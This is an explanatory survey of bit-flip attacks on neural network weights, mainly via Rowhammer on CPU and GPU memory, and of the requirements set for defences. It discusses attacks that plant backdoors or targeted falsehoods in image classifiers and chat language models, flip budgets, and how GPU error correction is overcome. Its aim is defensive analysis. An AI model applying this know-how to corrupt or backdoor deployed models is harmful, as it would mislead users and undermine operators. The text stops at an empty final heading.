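# Design goals for defences against bit-flip attacks on neural networks

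## What is a bit-flip attack, and what is a defence asked to do?

A trained neural network consists of many numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. To run the model, a computer loads the weights into memory and reads them again for every answer. A bit-flip attack changes a few of the stored bits while the model is in use. The model then starts to give wrong answers to ordinary inputs, even though nobody tampered with its training. The errors may appear everywhere or only where the attacker wants them. Most of the defences that researchers have built into models aim to make the attacker flip more bits, but don't guarantee that the attack will fail. They also aim to avoid retraining the model, spoiling its accuracy, slowing it much or restricting it to one kind of hardware.

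### A weight in memory

Training usually produces weights as floating-point numbers of 16 or 32 bits. To save memory and time, operators often convert them to small integers, commonly of 8 bits each, a step called quantisation. A scale factor, shared by a whole layer or by one part of it, turns the integers back into real numbers: the weight is the integer times the scale. The integers use a format called two's complement, in which the top bit counts as −128 and the other seven count as positive powers of two:

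value = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + 16·b₄ + 8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀

The number 5 is 00000101 in this format. If an attacker flips the top bit, which is the sign bit, the stored value becomes 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. With a scale of 0.01, the weight changes from 0.05 to −1.23. Flipping the lowest bit instead would change the weight from 0.05 to 0.04.

The first of these jumps is large compared with the other weights in the layer. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) sets the scale to the largest weight in the layer divided by 127. If the scale is 0.01, the largest weight is 1.27, and flipping the sign bit moves any weight by 1.28. A weight near zero therefore becomes one of the largest in its layer, with the opposite sign. Attack algorithms usually target the sign bit. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) ran three published attacks a total of 3,700 times on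 8-bit networks, and the sign bit changed in 80.4% of the 158,310 altered weights.

Floating-point weights are even more fragile. If the same 0.05 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to roughly 1.7 × 10³⁷. Rakin and colleagues found in simulation that one such flip in a randomly chosen weight could wreck an image classifier. An 8-bit integer stays between −128 and 127 whichever bits are flipped, so they chose quantised networks as the harder and more interesting target.

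### Rowhammer

Attackers usually flip bits by exploiting Rowhammer, a weakness of ordinary computer memory that researchers described in 2014. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charges leak, so the chip refreshes them every few dozen milliseconds. Repeatedly accessing one row makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak faster, and if a cell loses enough charge before the next refresh, its bit flips. The attacker's program doesn't need permission to access the neighbouring rows, and the attacker doesn't need physical access to the machine. However, only some cells flip, and their positions differ from chip to chip. This limits the flip budget, which is the number of chosen bits an attacker can flip on a given machine in the time available.

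Manufacturers have responded with error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits to repair or at least detect small numbers of flips, and with chips that refresh the neighbours of a heavily used row. Researchers have bypassed both. *GPUHammer* (2025) used Rowhammer on the memory of NVIDIA graphics processors, where many models run, and cut model accuracy by up to 80%. Besides Rowhammer, the realistic ways to corrupt stored weights include voltage and clock glitches, electromagnetic pulses and lasers, according to *BARE-AI* (2026).

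### From thirteen bits to a chosen lie

The field starts from a 2019 experiment by Rakin and colleagues on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with 8-bit weights. They tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Flipping 13 of the model's 93 million weight bits reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing, while flipping 100 bits at random lowered it by less than one percentage point. To choose the 13 bits, they searched for the most damaging ones using the model's weights, its gradients (the rates at which its error changes as each weight changes) and a small batch of sample images. The search did not need the training data or the correct labels.

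Much of the later defence work rests on the contrast between the effects of 13 chosen flips and 100 random ones. A large network tolerates random flips well and has few weak points. If a defender can hide those weak points, move them or make each one matter less, the effect of a skilled attack gets closer to that of a random one.

Rakin and colleagues flipped bits in simulation, while DeepHammer, published in 2020, used Rowhammer to flip bits in a computer's main memory. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) divides the literature into studies that assume an attacker can flip exactly the bits they choose and demonstrations on physical memory. Studies of the first kind measure flips to goal, the number of flipped bits an attack needs to reach a stated effect on a given model. They don't establish whether anyone could flip those particular bits on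 a real machine.

Attackers do not all want the same thing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Aegis*, distinguish these goals:

- An untargeted attack drags down accuracy in general, ideally to the level of guessing.
- A backdoor attack plants a response to a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image. Any input that carries the trigger gets the answer the attacker chose, and other inputs get their normal answers.
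- A sample-wise attack needs no trigger. It makes the model misjudge one particular input and leaves the rest alone.

Backdoor and sample-wise attacks both count as targeted, and researchers score them by attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that get the answer the attacker wanted. They are harder to notice than an attack that cuts a classifier's accuracy to 0.1%, because a model that errs only on one face or one road sign can pass every routine test. They also need few bit flips. Wang and colleagues cite a sample-wise attack on the same kind of 8-bit ResNet-18 that needed fewer than eight on average.

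Language models are no more robust, despite having billions of weights. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) made chat models give a false answer of the attacker's choosing to two questions, who the first American president was and which mountain is the world's highest. With 8-bit weights, this took 4 flips on Qwen3-8B, 7 on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 13 on Llama-3.1-8B. The attacked Qwen model still scored 81% on a set of school mathematics problems, whereas an earlier untargeted attack had reduced Qwen3-8B's score on the same problems to zero with a single flip.

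Flipping a handful of bits was enough to put a specific falsehood into a model of eight billion weights, but the attack may have been less precise than that suggests. The attacked Llama model scored 36% on a trivia test, against 61% after a different attack that used 50 flips, so its general knowledge probably suffered. The false answers were also plausible ones, a real president and a real mountain. When Guo and colleagues targeted names unrelated to the questions, the number of flips needed for Qwen3-8B (in 16-bit floating point) rose from 4 to 32. They also carried out the physical flips mainly on a machine with DDR3 memory, which is two generations behind the current standard.

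*Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) extends targeted attacks to systems in which a language model works through a task in several stages, and *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) aims to make a model generate output endlessly. Flips can also corrupt the program that runs the model. Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025), in *ObfusBFA*, describe an attack in which one flipped bit in a shared mathematical library corrupts every model that relies on it. They knew of only one earlier defence for compiled model programs and none for such libraries. Nearly all other defences protect weights.

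### What the attacker knows

Defence papers usually assume a powerful attacker. In the threat model of Wang and colleagues, the attacker runs a program on the same machine as the victim, can flip chosen bits precisely, and knows the model's architecture and every weight. The attacker also knows everything about the defence, including its algorithm and settings, except the random numbers the system draws while it runs. Velčický and colleagues also assume that the attacker can find where each weight sits in physical memory.

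This assumption is often reasonable because many deployed systems use published models, as Yan and colleagues point out, so anyone can download the weights and search them for bits to flip. For a proprietary model, the assumption is a deliberate worst case. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) instead considers three attackers with different levels of knowledge: one who knows nothing and causes random flips, one who knows the stored weights but not the configuration of the defence, and one who knows everything.

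The same papers set much tighter limits on which bits the attacker may flip. Liu and Chen let even their best-informed attacker alter only the 8-bit weights of a language model's linear layers, the large grids of numbers used in most of its computation. The attacker cannot alter the scale factors, the normalisation weights that keep signals in range, or any data the defence itself stores. Velčický and colleagues exclude the routine that decodes their protected weights, reasoning that it is normally stored in flash memory, which Rowhammer does not affect. Liu and Chen are open about their restriction, and it makes the problem tractable. It also means that a claim to withstand a fully informed attacker applies only to flips in the data that the defender chose to include.

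In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) note that most earlier attacks assume known weights, flips at exact positions, and weights that stay fixed after the search. Their untargeted attack, CoarseHammer, needs none of these, only the architecture. Quantised models keep a few small groups of numbers at high precision, such as the constants (biases) that a layer adds to its outputs, and almost any damage to them spreads widely. In six image and audio networks, a random flip in a typical bias group disturbed the output between 65 and 12,000 times as much as one in a typical group of 8-bit weights, measured by squared change. With ideal placement of the flips, the attack brought each of ten models down to chance accuracy in at least 81.5% of runs, and the median successful run took 24 flips or fewer.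 A defence that covers only the 8-bit weights would leave the high-precision numbers exposed.

### Three families of defence

Yan and colleagues sort the defences by where they intervene. Memory protection is meant to prevent bit flips or repair them immediately. It includes ECC, extra refreshing and schemes that surround important data with empty guard rows. It would protect everything in memory, not just models, but it often depends on particular chips or system software. An operator who rents a machine may be unable to choose either.

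Integrity checking detects bit flips after they happen. Before deployment, the defender records a checksum or hash, a short value computed from the weights, and the system recomputes it during use to see whether it has changed. This can detect both targeted and untargeted attacks. Wang and colleagues object that it generally needs a separate trusted process to monitor the model continuously, and that detecting a change does not by itself undo the harm.

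Hardening changes the model or its stored form so that a flipped bit does less damage. The defender might retrain the network with weights restricted to −1 and +1, add extra points where it can answer early, or store each weight in a code where changing one valid value into another takes several flips. Flips to goal is the natural measure of success for this family. The published requirements come mostly from papers that propose a hardening method. Families of defences can also be combined. For example, Wang and colleagues present their defence as an extra layer for machines that already have ECC.

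### The requirements

Wang and colleagues give the fullest early statement of what such a defence should do. They aim to make attacks harder rather than prevent them altogether, since an attacker who can flip enough bits will get through any defence of this kind. The defence should greatly increase the number of bit flips an attacker needs to reach their goal, even when the attacker knows how the defence works. Wang and colleagues also set conditions on how a defender may achieve this.

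The defence must be non-intrusive, meaning that it is easy to apply to a finished model without changing the original parameters. This rules out retraining from scratch, which is costly for a large model and impossible without the training data. The defence must also be platform-independent, so that it works on any hardware, operating system or deep-learning library. This rules out methods that need a new processor or custom code for one maker's graphics chips. Finally, it must be utility-preserving, meaning that it has a negligible effect on the model's ordinary work and causes no large loss of accuracy.

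Three years later, Liu and Chen list four objectives in their work on language models. Two are also on the earlier list: increasing the effort an attack requires and preserving the model's utility. The other two are reliability under random errors and what they call system efficiency, a limit on added delay and storage.

| Requirement | Wang and colleagues | Liu and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cost | Many more flips for a targeted attack, even with the defence known | Less harm from a few targeted flips, more effort to cause severe damage |
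| Random errors | Not listed | No catastrophic failures |
| Changes to the model | Original parameters stay as they are | Not listed |
| Platform | Any hardware, operating system or library | Not listed |
| Accuracy | Negligible effect | Preserved, with any loss from rounding measured |
| Delay | No separate limit | Limited |
| Storage | Not listed | Limited |

Random errors are on the newer list because Liu and Chen found exceptions to the reassuring 2019 result. They randomly flipped 3 in every 10,000 weight bits of OPT-125M, a small language model, which meant many thousands of flips at once. Most of the 500 trials did little harm, but the model collapsed in 26 of them. When they traced representative collapses, they found single bits that could cause a collapse on their own.

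The limits on delay and storage fill a gap in the 2023 requirements, which do not rule out a defence for using too much memory. The encoding of Velčický and colleagues needs no retraining and does not change accuracy, but it takes at least 50% more memory. They report that Aegis, which Wang and colleagues built to meet their own requirements, adds more than three times the original size when the network is small. If a language model already fills the memory of its graphics processors, a 50% increase could be enough to make a defence unusable.

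The newer list leaves out the 2023 requirement that a defence be non-intrusive, which is different from being training-free. Rotated Robustness needs no training, but it mathematically rotates the weights it protects and stores new integers in their place. That is intrusive under the strict 2023 wording, though it is acceptable if the rule was meant to spare the defender from retraining. Aegis leaves the original weights unchanged but trains additional classifiers beside them, which takes data and computing time. Which property matters more depends on the resources the operator has.

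Neither list gives any numbers. Yan and colleagues report an accuracy loss of about 1.2% from Aegis, and operators might disagree about whether that is negligible. How difficult a defence should make an attack is even less clear, because a number of flips is meaningful only relative to how many an attacker can make on a particular machine. Wang and colleagues mention that DeepHammer was limited to 24 flips. A defence that raises the number required from 5 to 50 would stop an attacker with that limit, but would make very little difference to one who can flip several hundred bits.

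## Why do defences try to make the attack costlier rather than impossible?

Defenders who try to raise the number of flips are relying on a short argument:

1. An attacker who can flip enough stored bits can defeat any hardening.
2. Every chosen flip takes time, and Rowhammer can flip a bit only if it sits on a weak memory cell.
3. The attacker has limited time, and the machine has a limited number of weak cells.

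Conclusion: a defence works if the attacker needs more flips than they can make.

An attacker who can flip any of a model's weight bits can turn it into any other model with the same architecture and number format, because the two models are bit strings of equal length and the attacker only has to flip the bits that differ. The ResNet-18 that Rakin and colleagues attacked has 93 million weight bits, so at most 93 million flips separate it from any other 8-bit ResNet-18, including useless ones and ones with a backdoor. Hardening can lengthen the string or change how it encodes the weights, but the attacker can still write to it. Wang and colleagues accept this, so they aim to make the attack harder. Velčický and colleagues offer something closer to a guarantee, but it also concerns how hard the attack is, not whether it is possible. They claim that attacks on a model protected by their codes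 will need several times as many flips as attacks on an unprotected one, even if the attacks have not yet been invented.

The premise covers hardening alone. A memory chip without weak cells would stop the attack outright, and integrity checking with a safe record could in principle catch every change. It also does little harm by itself, since nobody can flip 93 million chosen bits. The other two premises carry most of the argument, and they lead to a condition:

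flips to goal > flip budget

The number of bit flips an attack needs depends on the model, the defence and the attacker's aim. Hardening changes this number but not the number of flips the attacker can make, which depends on the machine, the method of flipping bits and the time available.

Researchers normally measure flips to goal by running the best attacks they have. This gives an upper limit, because a better search might find a smaller set of bits. A defence has failed if the measured number is below the flip budget, but a number above the budget shows only that the defence withstood the attacks tried. A proven minimum, which Velčický and colleagues claim to guarantee, would be stronger evidence. However, their guarantee is a multiple of the number of flips needed to reach the same goal on the unprotected model, which can be very small.

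### Two ways to price a flip

How much protection a defence gains by requiring more flips depends on how the attack's difficulty grows with the number of flips. In the simplest model, every flip takes the same time c, so n flips take n × c. In a second model, time doesn't matter, but the attacker can hit each required bit only with probability p, independently of the others, so the chance of hitting all n bits is pⁿ. The numbers below are illustrative rather than measured.

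| Flips needed | Time at 100 seconds per flip | Chance of success, p = 0.5 | Chance of success, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 minutes | 3% | 95% |
| 24 | 40 minutes | 1 in 17 million | 79% |
| 50 | 83 minutes | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | 61% |
| 500 | 14 hours | effectively zero | 0.7% |

If extra flips only take more time, a defence that raises the number needed from 5 to 50 makes the attack ten times longer, and a patient attacker will still finish. If each flip has a 50% chance of success and all of them must succeed, the same defence cuts the attacker's chance from 3% to practically zero. But this result depends heavily on the success rate per flip. At 99% per flip, an attacker who needs 50 flips still succeeds more often than not.

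Wang and colleagues judge the difficulty of an attack mostly by how long it takes. They report that one flip takes tens or even hundreds of seconds, estimate that 50 flips take several hours, and call an attacker who can make 500 flips unrealistically strong. At 100 seconds per flip, 500 flips would take about 14 hours. That is a long time for an attack to go unnoticed, but many servers run for weeks, so the attacker could have enough time to finish.

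### What attackers do when a bit will not flip

The second model describes part of the problem. Operating systems allocate memory in pages, typically of 4 kilobytes (32,768 bits). To flip several particular bits in one page, the attacker needs a physical page with weak cells at exactly those positions. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, calculated the probability of finding one in a search area of 128 megabytes, with 34 weak cells per page. A suitable page almost certainly exists if the attacker needs one particular bit. The probability is about 3% for two bits and about 0.003% for three. These figures may be too high, because a weak cell usually flips in only one direction and the calculation counts all weak cells, whichever way they flip.

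Tol and colleagues responded by designing a different attack. It flips at most one bit per page and spreads the changes over the whole network, whereas some earlier attacks concentrated on the final layer. Each flip is easy to place because the attacker no longer needs a page where several specific flips are all possible. On real hardware, ten flips planted a backdoor in ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with an attack success rate of 92%, while clean accuracy stayed above 89%.

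An attacker who needs several flips in one page can take more time and make them one by one. Wang and colleagues tested this physically on an unprotected classifier. They flipped ten bits in sequence while the page moved around in memory, so no single location had to have weak cells at every target bit.

The attacker can also choose different bits. In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) found three sets of bits (13, 18 and 20 bits) that each reduced the same image classifier, VGG-16, to about 11% accuracy on a ten-category task, where guessing gives 10%. They also simulated a defender who protects the most vulnerable bits. In each of ten rounds, they searched for a damaging set of bits, then excluded those bits from the next round. The attack remained about as effective throughout. They concluded that there are too many vulnerable bits for this kind of protection to work.

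The same team tested how far substitution can make up for better memory. Their chips had about 600,000 weak cells, and they randomly removed most of these from the attacker's list to imitate sturdier chips. With one in a thousand weak cells left, the attack still succeeded on two large classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-11. Under the coin-toss model, a thousandfold fall in p would have left any attack needing several flips with almost no chance of success. The attack did fail at that level on VGG-16 and on ResNet-20, by far the smallest of the four models. ResNet-20 occupies few memory pages, so the attacker had few alternatives.

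Substituting other bits may add only a few flips to an attack. When Yao and colleagues used a weaker form of Rowhammer that left them about 3,300 weak cells, AlexNet took 7 flips instead of 5 and VGG-11 took 6 instead of 3. Real attacks therefore lie between the two attack models. When weak cells are scarce, the attacker has to use less damaging bits and flip more of them, but the chance of success doesn't collapse until the alternatives run out.

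Defenders should therefore measure how much effort the easiest way of doing comparable damage takes, because the feasibility condition depends on it. Making one damaging set of bits harder to use achieves little if another set of similar size does the same harm. Liu and Chen report that with their defence, an attacker would have to change thousands of stored bits to reproduce a failure that one flip had caused in the unprotected model. That figure applies to recreating a specified failure, and comparable damage could take far fewer changes.

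### The work factor

Security engineers reasoned this way long before anyone attacked a neural network. In a 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight design principles for secure systems, plus two from physical security that they thought applied only imperfectly to computers. One of those two was the work factor principle, that designers should compare the effort needed to get past a protection with the attacker's resources.

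Whether a password gives adequate protection depends on how fast the attacker can guess. A four-letter password has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. It is adequate against someone who types one guess per second and needs about five days to try them all, but not against a program that makes a million guesses per second and needs less than half a second.

Smith (2012) explains why Saltzer and Schroeder were cautious about the work factor. Attackers in the 1970s often got in by finding a flaw, without systematic trial and error. A designer can count possible passwords but can't reliably calculate how long someone will take to find an unknown flaw. Smith reports that most analysts now accept the work factor as a principle, partly because the field has more experience with other kinds of weakness. He adds that the work factors for different weaknesses often can't be compared directly. For example,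 guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server both involve trial and error, but they require very different kinds of effort.

Flips to goal, the number of bit flips an attacker needs to succeed, measures how hard one route is, usually the one through the quantised weights. A defence can multiply that number and leave attacks through the high-precision biases or a shared mathematical library as easy as before.

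The analogy with encryption also makes these defences look stronger than they are. Every extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys to try, whereas an extra required flip may add only a minute or two. Velčický and colleagues report that their codes raised the number of flips by up to 12.4 times for 8-bit networks. Adding four bits to a key multiplies the number of keys by 16. The increase in flips may still be enough to stop an attack, but only if the number of flips the attacker can make is small and stays small.

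### Where the argument can fail

The flip budget could grow. Yao and colleagues needed 66, 82 and 96 seconds of hammering for their sets of 13, 18 and 20 bits, or about 5 seconds per flip. At that rate, 500 flips would take about 42 minutes instead of 14 hours. This is about 20 times faster than the 100 seconds per flip in the table, a larger factor than the 12.4-fold gain from the codes. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the attack by Wang and colleagues needed several flips in one page and DeepHammer used one flip per page, but an attacker can choose either method. The figure of 24 flips, which Wang and colleagues treat as DeepHammer's limit, is also a weak basis for a budget, because it is just the most flips that any of 12 models needed in the results of Yao and colleagues.

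The hammering times also leave out preparation. Yao and colleagues spent about five hours mapping the weak cells in each bank (a subdivision of a memory chip) and about two minutes searching for each set of bits. An attacker can do both before the attack begins. A defence that doubles the number of flips needed doesn't double the mapping time.

The coin-toss model also has to account for retries. Suppose p = 0.5 is the chance that each attempt succeeds, and successful flips stay in place. The attacker then retries only the bits that failed. Each bit takes two attempts on average, so 50 flips take about 100 attempts rather than 10¹⁵, and the number of attempts again grows in proportion to the number of flips. If p is instead the chance that a bit sits on a weak cell, hammering the same place again won't help, because the positions of weak cells are mostly fixed. The attacker has to move the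 data, use other bits or find another machine.

A defence can also greatly multiply the number of flips an attack needs and still leave the attack practical, if the original number was tiny. Liu and Chen cite an attack that plants a backdoor with a single flip. A twelvefold increase would bring that to 12 flips, which would take 20 minutes at 100 seconds each.

A longer attack gives defenders more time to act, even against a patient attacker. Yao and colleagues note that flipped bits generally do not survive a memory reset or a reboot, and Rowhammer leaves the original model file on disk untouched. If the operator reloads the weights from that file at regular intervals, the attacker has to start again each time. The number of flips between reloads is then at most the reload interval divided by the time per flip. With hourly reloading, that is 36 flips at 100 seconds each, or 720 at 5 seconds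 each.

Reloading protects a hardened model much better than an unhardened one. Suppose the operator reloads the model every hour and each flip takes 5 seconds. An attack that needs 24 flips takes two minutes, so the attacker could control the model for the other 58 minutes of each hour. If hardening raises the number to 240 flips, the attack takes 20 minutes and leaves the attacker 40 minutes of control. An attack that needs more than 720 flips cannot finish before the next reload. A defence that only slows an attack can therefore still defeat it if the operator reloads often enough. The operator must also reload from the original file, because in the physical test by Wang and colleagues, the flips survived when the operating system moved the altered page to disk and back.

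The extra time helps less if the operator only waits for visible symptoms, since a targeted attack may show none even after the last flip. Integrity checks have more chances to catch a slow attack than a fast one, but they usually depend on a separate trusted process, which Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

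## How many bits can an attacker flip in practice?

Published figures range from 24 bits to several hundred thousand per gigabyte, largely because papers count different things. Some count every weak cell that hammering exposes in a memory chip, while others count only the flips that landed on weights the attacker wanted to change. Defence papers have treated 24 as a limit, but it is neither kind of count.

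### Where 24 came from

Wang and colleagues normally allowed the attacker 50 flips when they tested Aegis, about twice what they took to be DeepHammer's maximum. Yao and colleagues, who developed DeepHammer, set no such maximum and stopped their search once a model's accuracy fell to the level of guessing. That took 24 flips for ResNet-18 and 2 for MobileNet-V2, a compact image classifier. In a side experiment on a double-width ResNet-20, they let the search run to 30 flips.

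Their setup had a higher limit of about 180 flips, because they flipped one bit per memory page and moved all the target pages into position together, using a part of the operating system that could hold about 180 pages at once. Every attack finished in under ten minutes, not counting the time spent mapping weak cells beforehand.

In their physical test, Wang and colleagues used ten flips to plant a backdoor in ResNet-32, a small classifier. The attack success rate was 77.8% on the unprotected model and 2.0% on the one protected by Aegis. They extrapolated their estimates for 50 and 500 flips from this slow case, in which the attacker had to keep returning to the same page.

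### Weak cells and chosen bits

The module that Yao and colleagues attacked held 4 gigabytes, or about 34 billion bits. Hammering flipped roughly 600,000 of them, or one in 57,000. Only a few of these flips are useful for changing a particular weight, because a weak cell must match the target bit's position and flip in the required direction.

An attacker may be able to influence which physical page holds a given part of the model, but can't move the bits within that page. A page has 32,768 bit positions, so 600,000 weak cells give the attacker an average of about 18 cells to choose from for each position.

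Needing each bit to flip in a particular direction roughly halves that number, since most weak cells flip only one way. When Yao and colleagues used a weaker form of hammering, 1,876 cells flipped from 0 to 1 and 1,468 from 1 to 0. More than 70% of the bits they selected in VGG-16 had to flip from 1 to 0. A reboot can also reverse the directions, because the memory controller scrambles the data it stores and picks a new scrambling key when the machine starts. An old map of weak cells will then have the right positions but the wrong directions, though correcting it took only a few minutes.

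An attacker has about nine usable places for each target bit on a module that Yao and colleagues called highly vulnerable. On a module with a thousandth as many weak cells, about 98% of positions would have no candidate, and the attacker would have to substitute other bits.

Hammering can also flip bits the attacker didn't intend to flip. More than 60% of the vulnerable pages in the DDR3 module had at least two weak cells. Yao and colleagues were surprised to find that extra flips made their attack less damaging, so they hammered in a way that suppressed them. Extra flips are a bigger problem for a backdoor attack, which has to preserve accuracy on clean inputs.

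### Fitting the attack to the chip

In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that unintended flips make most published backdoor attacks unreliable, and that reported successes often reflect one favourable result on one device. They tested three 8-gigabyte DDR4 modules, from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and mapped about one gigabyte of each. They found weak cells in 7.1% of pages on the SK Hynix module, 36.7% on the Micron and 60.9% on the Samsung.

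A memory module with more weak cells isn't necessarily easier for an attacker to use. OneFlip, an attack from 2025, plants a backdoor in a floating-point model by flipping a single bit. When Roy and colleagues ran it against ResNet-20, it performed well on the SK Hynix module, which had the fewest weak pages. On the Samsung module, its attack success rate was 66.7% and the model's clean accuracy fell to 64.2%, because hammering to flip the intended bit also flipped many others.

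ROBBIN starts from the flips that each page of a particular chip reliably produces, including those the attacker doesn't want, rather than from a list of bits to change. It then looks for a placement of the model whose combined flips favour the backdoor without reducing accuracy too much. The table compares ROBBIN with the attack by Tol and colleagues, which aims for one flip per page. Roy and colleagues ran both attacks on 8-bit models, and the ranges in the table cover the results from the three modules.

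| Model and attack | Pages hammered | Bits flipped | Attack success rate | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, Roy and colleagues | 13–16 | 70–86 | about 90% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-20, Tol and colleagues | 45–50 | 100–115 | 83–87% | 80.4% |
| VGG-16, Roy and colleagues | 22–48 | 201–434 | above 90% | 91.4% |
| VGG-16, Tol and colleagues | 95–112 | 539–3,409 | about 63% | 91.8% |

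The last row shows that an attack can cause far more flips than the attacker intended. On the Micron module, the attack hammered 112 pages to get one flip in each, but caused 3,409 flips.

The comparison may be unfair to the older attack. Tol and colleagues planted their own backdoor in a ResNet-20 with ten flips, while the version Roy and colleagues ran used at least 45 pages. Roy and colleagues also assume that unintended flips are inevitable, but Yao and colleagues reported suppressing them on DDR3. If suppression is also possible on DDR4, the older attacks would do better than these results suggest.

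ROBBIN's success rate also needs a correction, because its trigger, a patch covering about a tenth of the image, causes many of the misclassifications even when the weights are unchanged. In one test on the Micron module, the attack success rate on the 8-bit ResNet-20 was 95%. When the researchers kept the model out of all the pages with weak cells, it was still 62%, which they say matches the effect of the trigger alone. The flips therefore added about 33 percentage points to the success rate and lowered clean accuracy from 91% to 86%.

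Even so, ROBBIN made 434 flips on ordinary desktop hardware, close to the 500 that Wang and colleagues considered unrealistic. Roy and colleagues do not report how long this took, but they hammer each page for 500 refresh cycles, which is 32 seconds if a cycle lasts the usual 64 milliseconds. The flips were spread over 22 pages, so the hammering would have taken about 12 minutes, or less than 2 seconds per flip. Mapping the weak cells and placing the pages would take additional time.

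The attacker chose 22 pages, not 434 individual bits, and accepted whatever flips came with them. An attack that could choose its bits freely would need far fewer. Roy and colleagues cite an earlier one, ProFlip, that plants a backdoor in ResNet-20 with 12 flips. ROBBIN used 70 to 86, but all of them were flips the chip would actually produce. The number of freely chosen flips an attack needs is therefore a poor measure of how hard ROBBIN's task is. The number of pages is a better one, because each page takes a fixed amount of hammering however many bits flip in it. A defence that raises the number of freely chosen flips from 12 to 100 might add many pages to this attack or only a few. These tests don't show which, because the models had no hardening.

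### From eight flips to hundreds of thousands

All of these attacks target a computer's main memory. Graphics processors have their own memory, and until 2025 nobody had shown that Rowhammer worked on NVIDIA's cards. *GPUHammer* reported eight flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. Error correction (ECC) was turned off. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a single 16-bit floating-point weight cut accuracy by 56% to 80% across five image classifiers.

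The researchers found the eight flips by hammering only four of the card's banks. At the same rate, the whole card would have about 770 weak cells, which is still very few for 48 gigabytes. That scarcity would have been a strong argument for hardening, because an attacker would have struggled to make even ten chosen flips in an 8-bit model.

The argument weakened within about a year. Three more attacks on the A6000 appeared in 2026: GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer. Several of the *GPUHammer* researchers then found a way to hammer much more intensively, described in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). They told NVIDIA in April 2026 and kept the method confidential until late August at the company's request. The table gives the flip rates listed in *GPUThor*, with figures for the earlier attacks taken from their original papers.

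| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| Lin and colleagues | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| Lin and colleagues | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| Lin and colleagues | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| Lin and colleagues | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

Lin and colleagues measured their rates with ECC off, and they too extrapolated from four banks per card. Their rates for graphics memory are in the same range as those for ordinary memory. The DDR3 module that Yao and colleagues attacked yielded about 150,000 flips per gigabyte, somewhat more than the A6000 and less than half as many as the A5000. The highest rate that Lin and colleagues cite for DDR4 is 550,000 flips per gigabyte.

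The A6000's measured flip rate rose about 7,000-fold between 2025 and 2026 because researchers learned to hammer it better; the card did not change. A defender who set a target for flips to goal in 2025, using the best figures then available for this card, would have based it on what one research group could do that year. Any card that looks safe today could look that way only because researchers have not yet learned to hammer it well.

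Lin and colleagues found no flips on the other NVIDIA cards they tried:

- the RTX 3080 Mobile and the A10
- several workstation cards of the newer Ada generation, from the A2000 to the A6000 Ada
- the L4, L40 and RTX 4090
- the A30, which uses HBM2, a type of memory with stacked chips

They hammered one gigabyte on each of these cards, and suggest that the cards may have different built-in protection, which better hammering might overcome, or may not be vulnerable at all. The RTX 3080 Mobile and the A10 belong to the same chip family as the four vulnerable cards, so chip family alone doesn't show whether a card is vulnerable. The list also omits the A100 and H100, data-centre processors that use HBM. An operator running a large language model on those can conclude very little from the GPU results about whether the flip budget is high or low.

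Even on the vulnerable cards, these figures are counts of weak cells. An attacker cannot turn 377,552 flips per gigabyte into 377,552 chosen changes to a model, because the same limits on position, direction and page apply as in main memory. The attacks of 2026 mostly avoid this problem by targeting something other than the weights.

### What gets past error correction

NVIDIA recommends turning on ECC as the main defence against Rowhammer, and it was enough to stop the four earlier GPU attacks. According to Lin and colleagues, the code on these cards protects data in groups of 16 bytes. In each group, it can repair one flipped bit and detect two, but it cannot repair two. If three bits flip, it may treat the result as a single error and change the wrong bit.

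Errors this large are rare even under heavy hammering. With ECC off, the researchers found 387 groups with two flipped bits and 2 groups with three, across four banks on each of four cards. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double errors and both triple errors. The researchers could turn ECC on only for the A6000, because the cloud provider renting them the other three cards did not offer the option. On that card, they recorded 94 double errors and one triple error in four banks. The ECC treated the triple error as a single flip and changed a fourth bit, and the card kept running without raising an alarm.

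ECC still protects well against an attacker who targets the weights directly. An attack that needs 24 flips in 24 different places fails because the memory corrects each one. Only triple errors, which are rare, change data without stopping the card, and with one usable error in four banks, the attacker has almost no choice of which weight to change.

However, a double error is useful to an attacker who only wants the service to fail. When the card detects one, it stops every running program and needs a reset. Lin and colleagues could cause this about once an hour on the A6000. An untargeted attack on accuracy also aims to make a model useless, but causing a crash requires no knowledge of the model. Hardening the model does not prevent this, but a crash is easier to notice than a wrong answer.

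Detection also comes slightly too late, because the card keeps running programs for about 10 milliseconds after a double error, and those programs can use the corrupted data. The ECC often alters further bits, so a double error left 2 to 13 wrong bits, about 5 on average. Ten milliseconds is of little use for making a model give false answers, but it was enough for the researchers to take control of the computer.

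### Write access to everything

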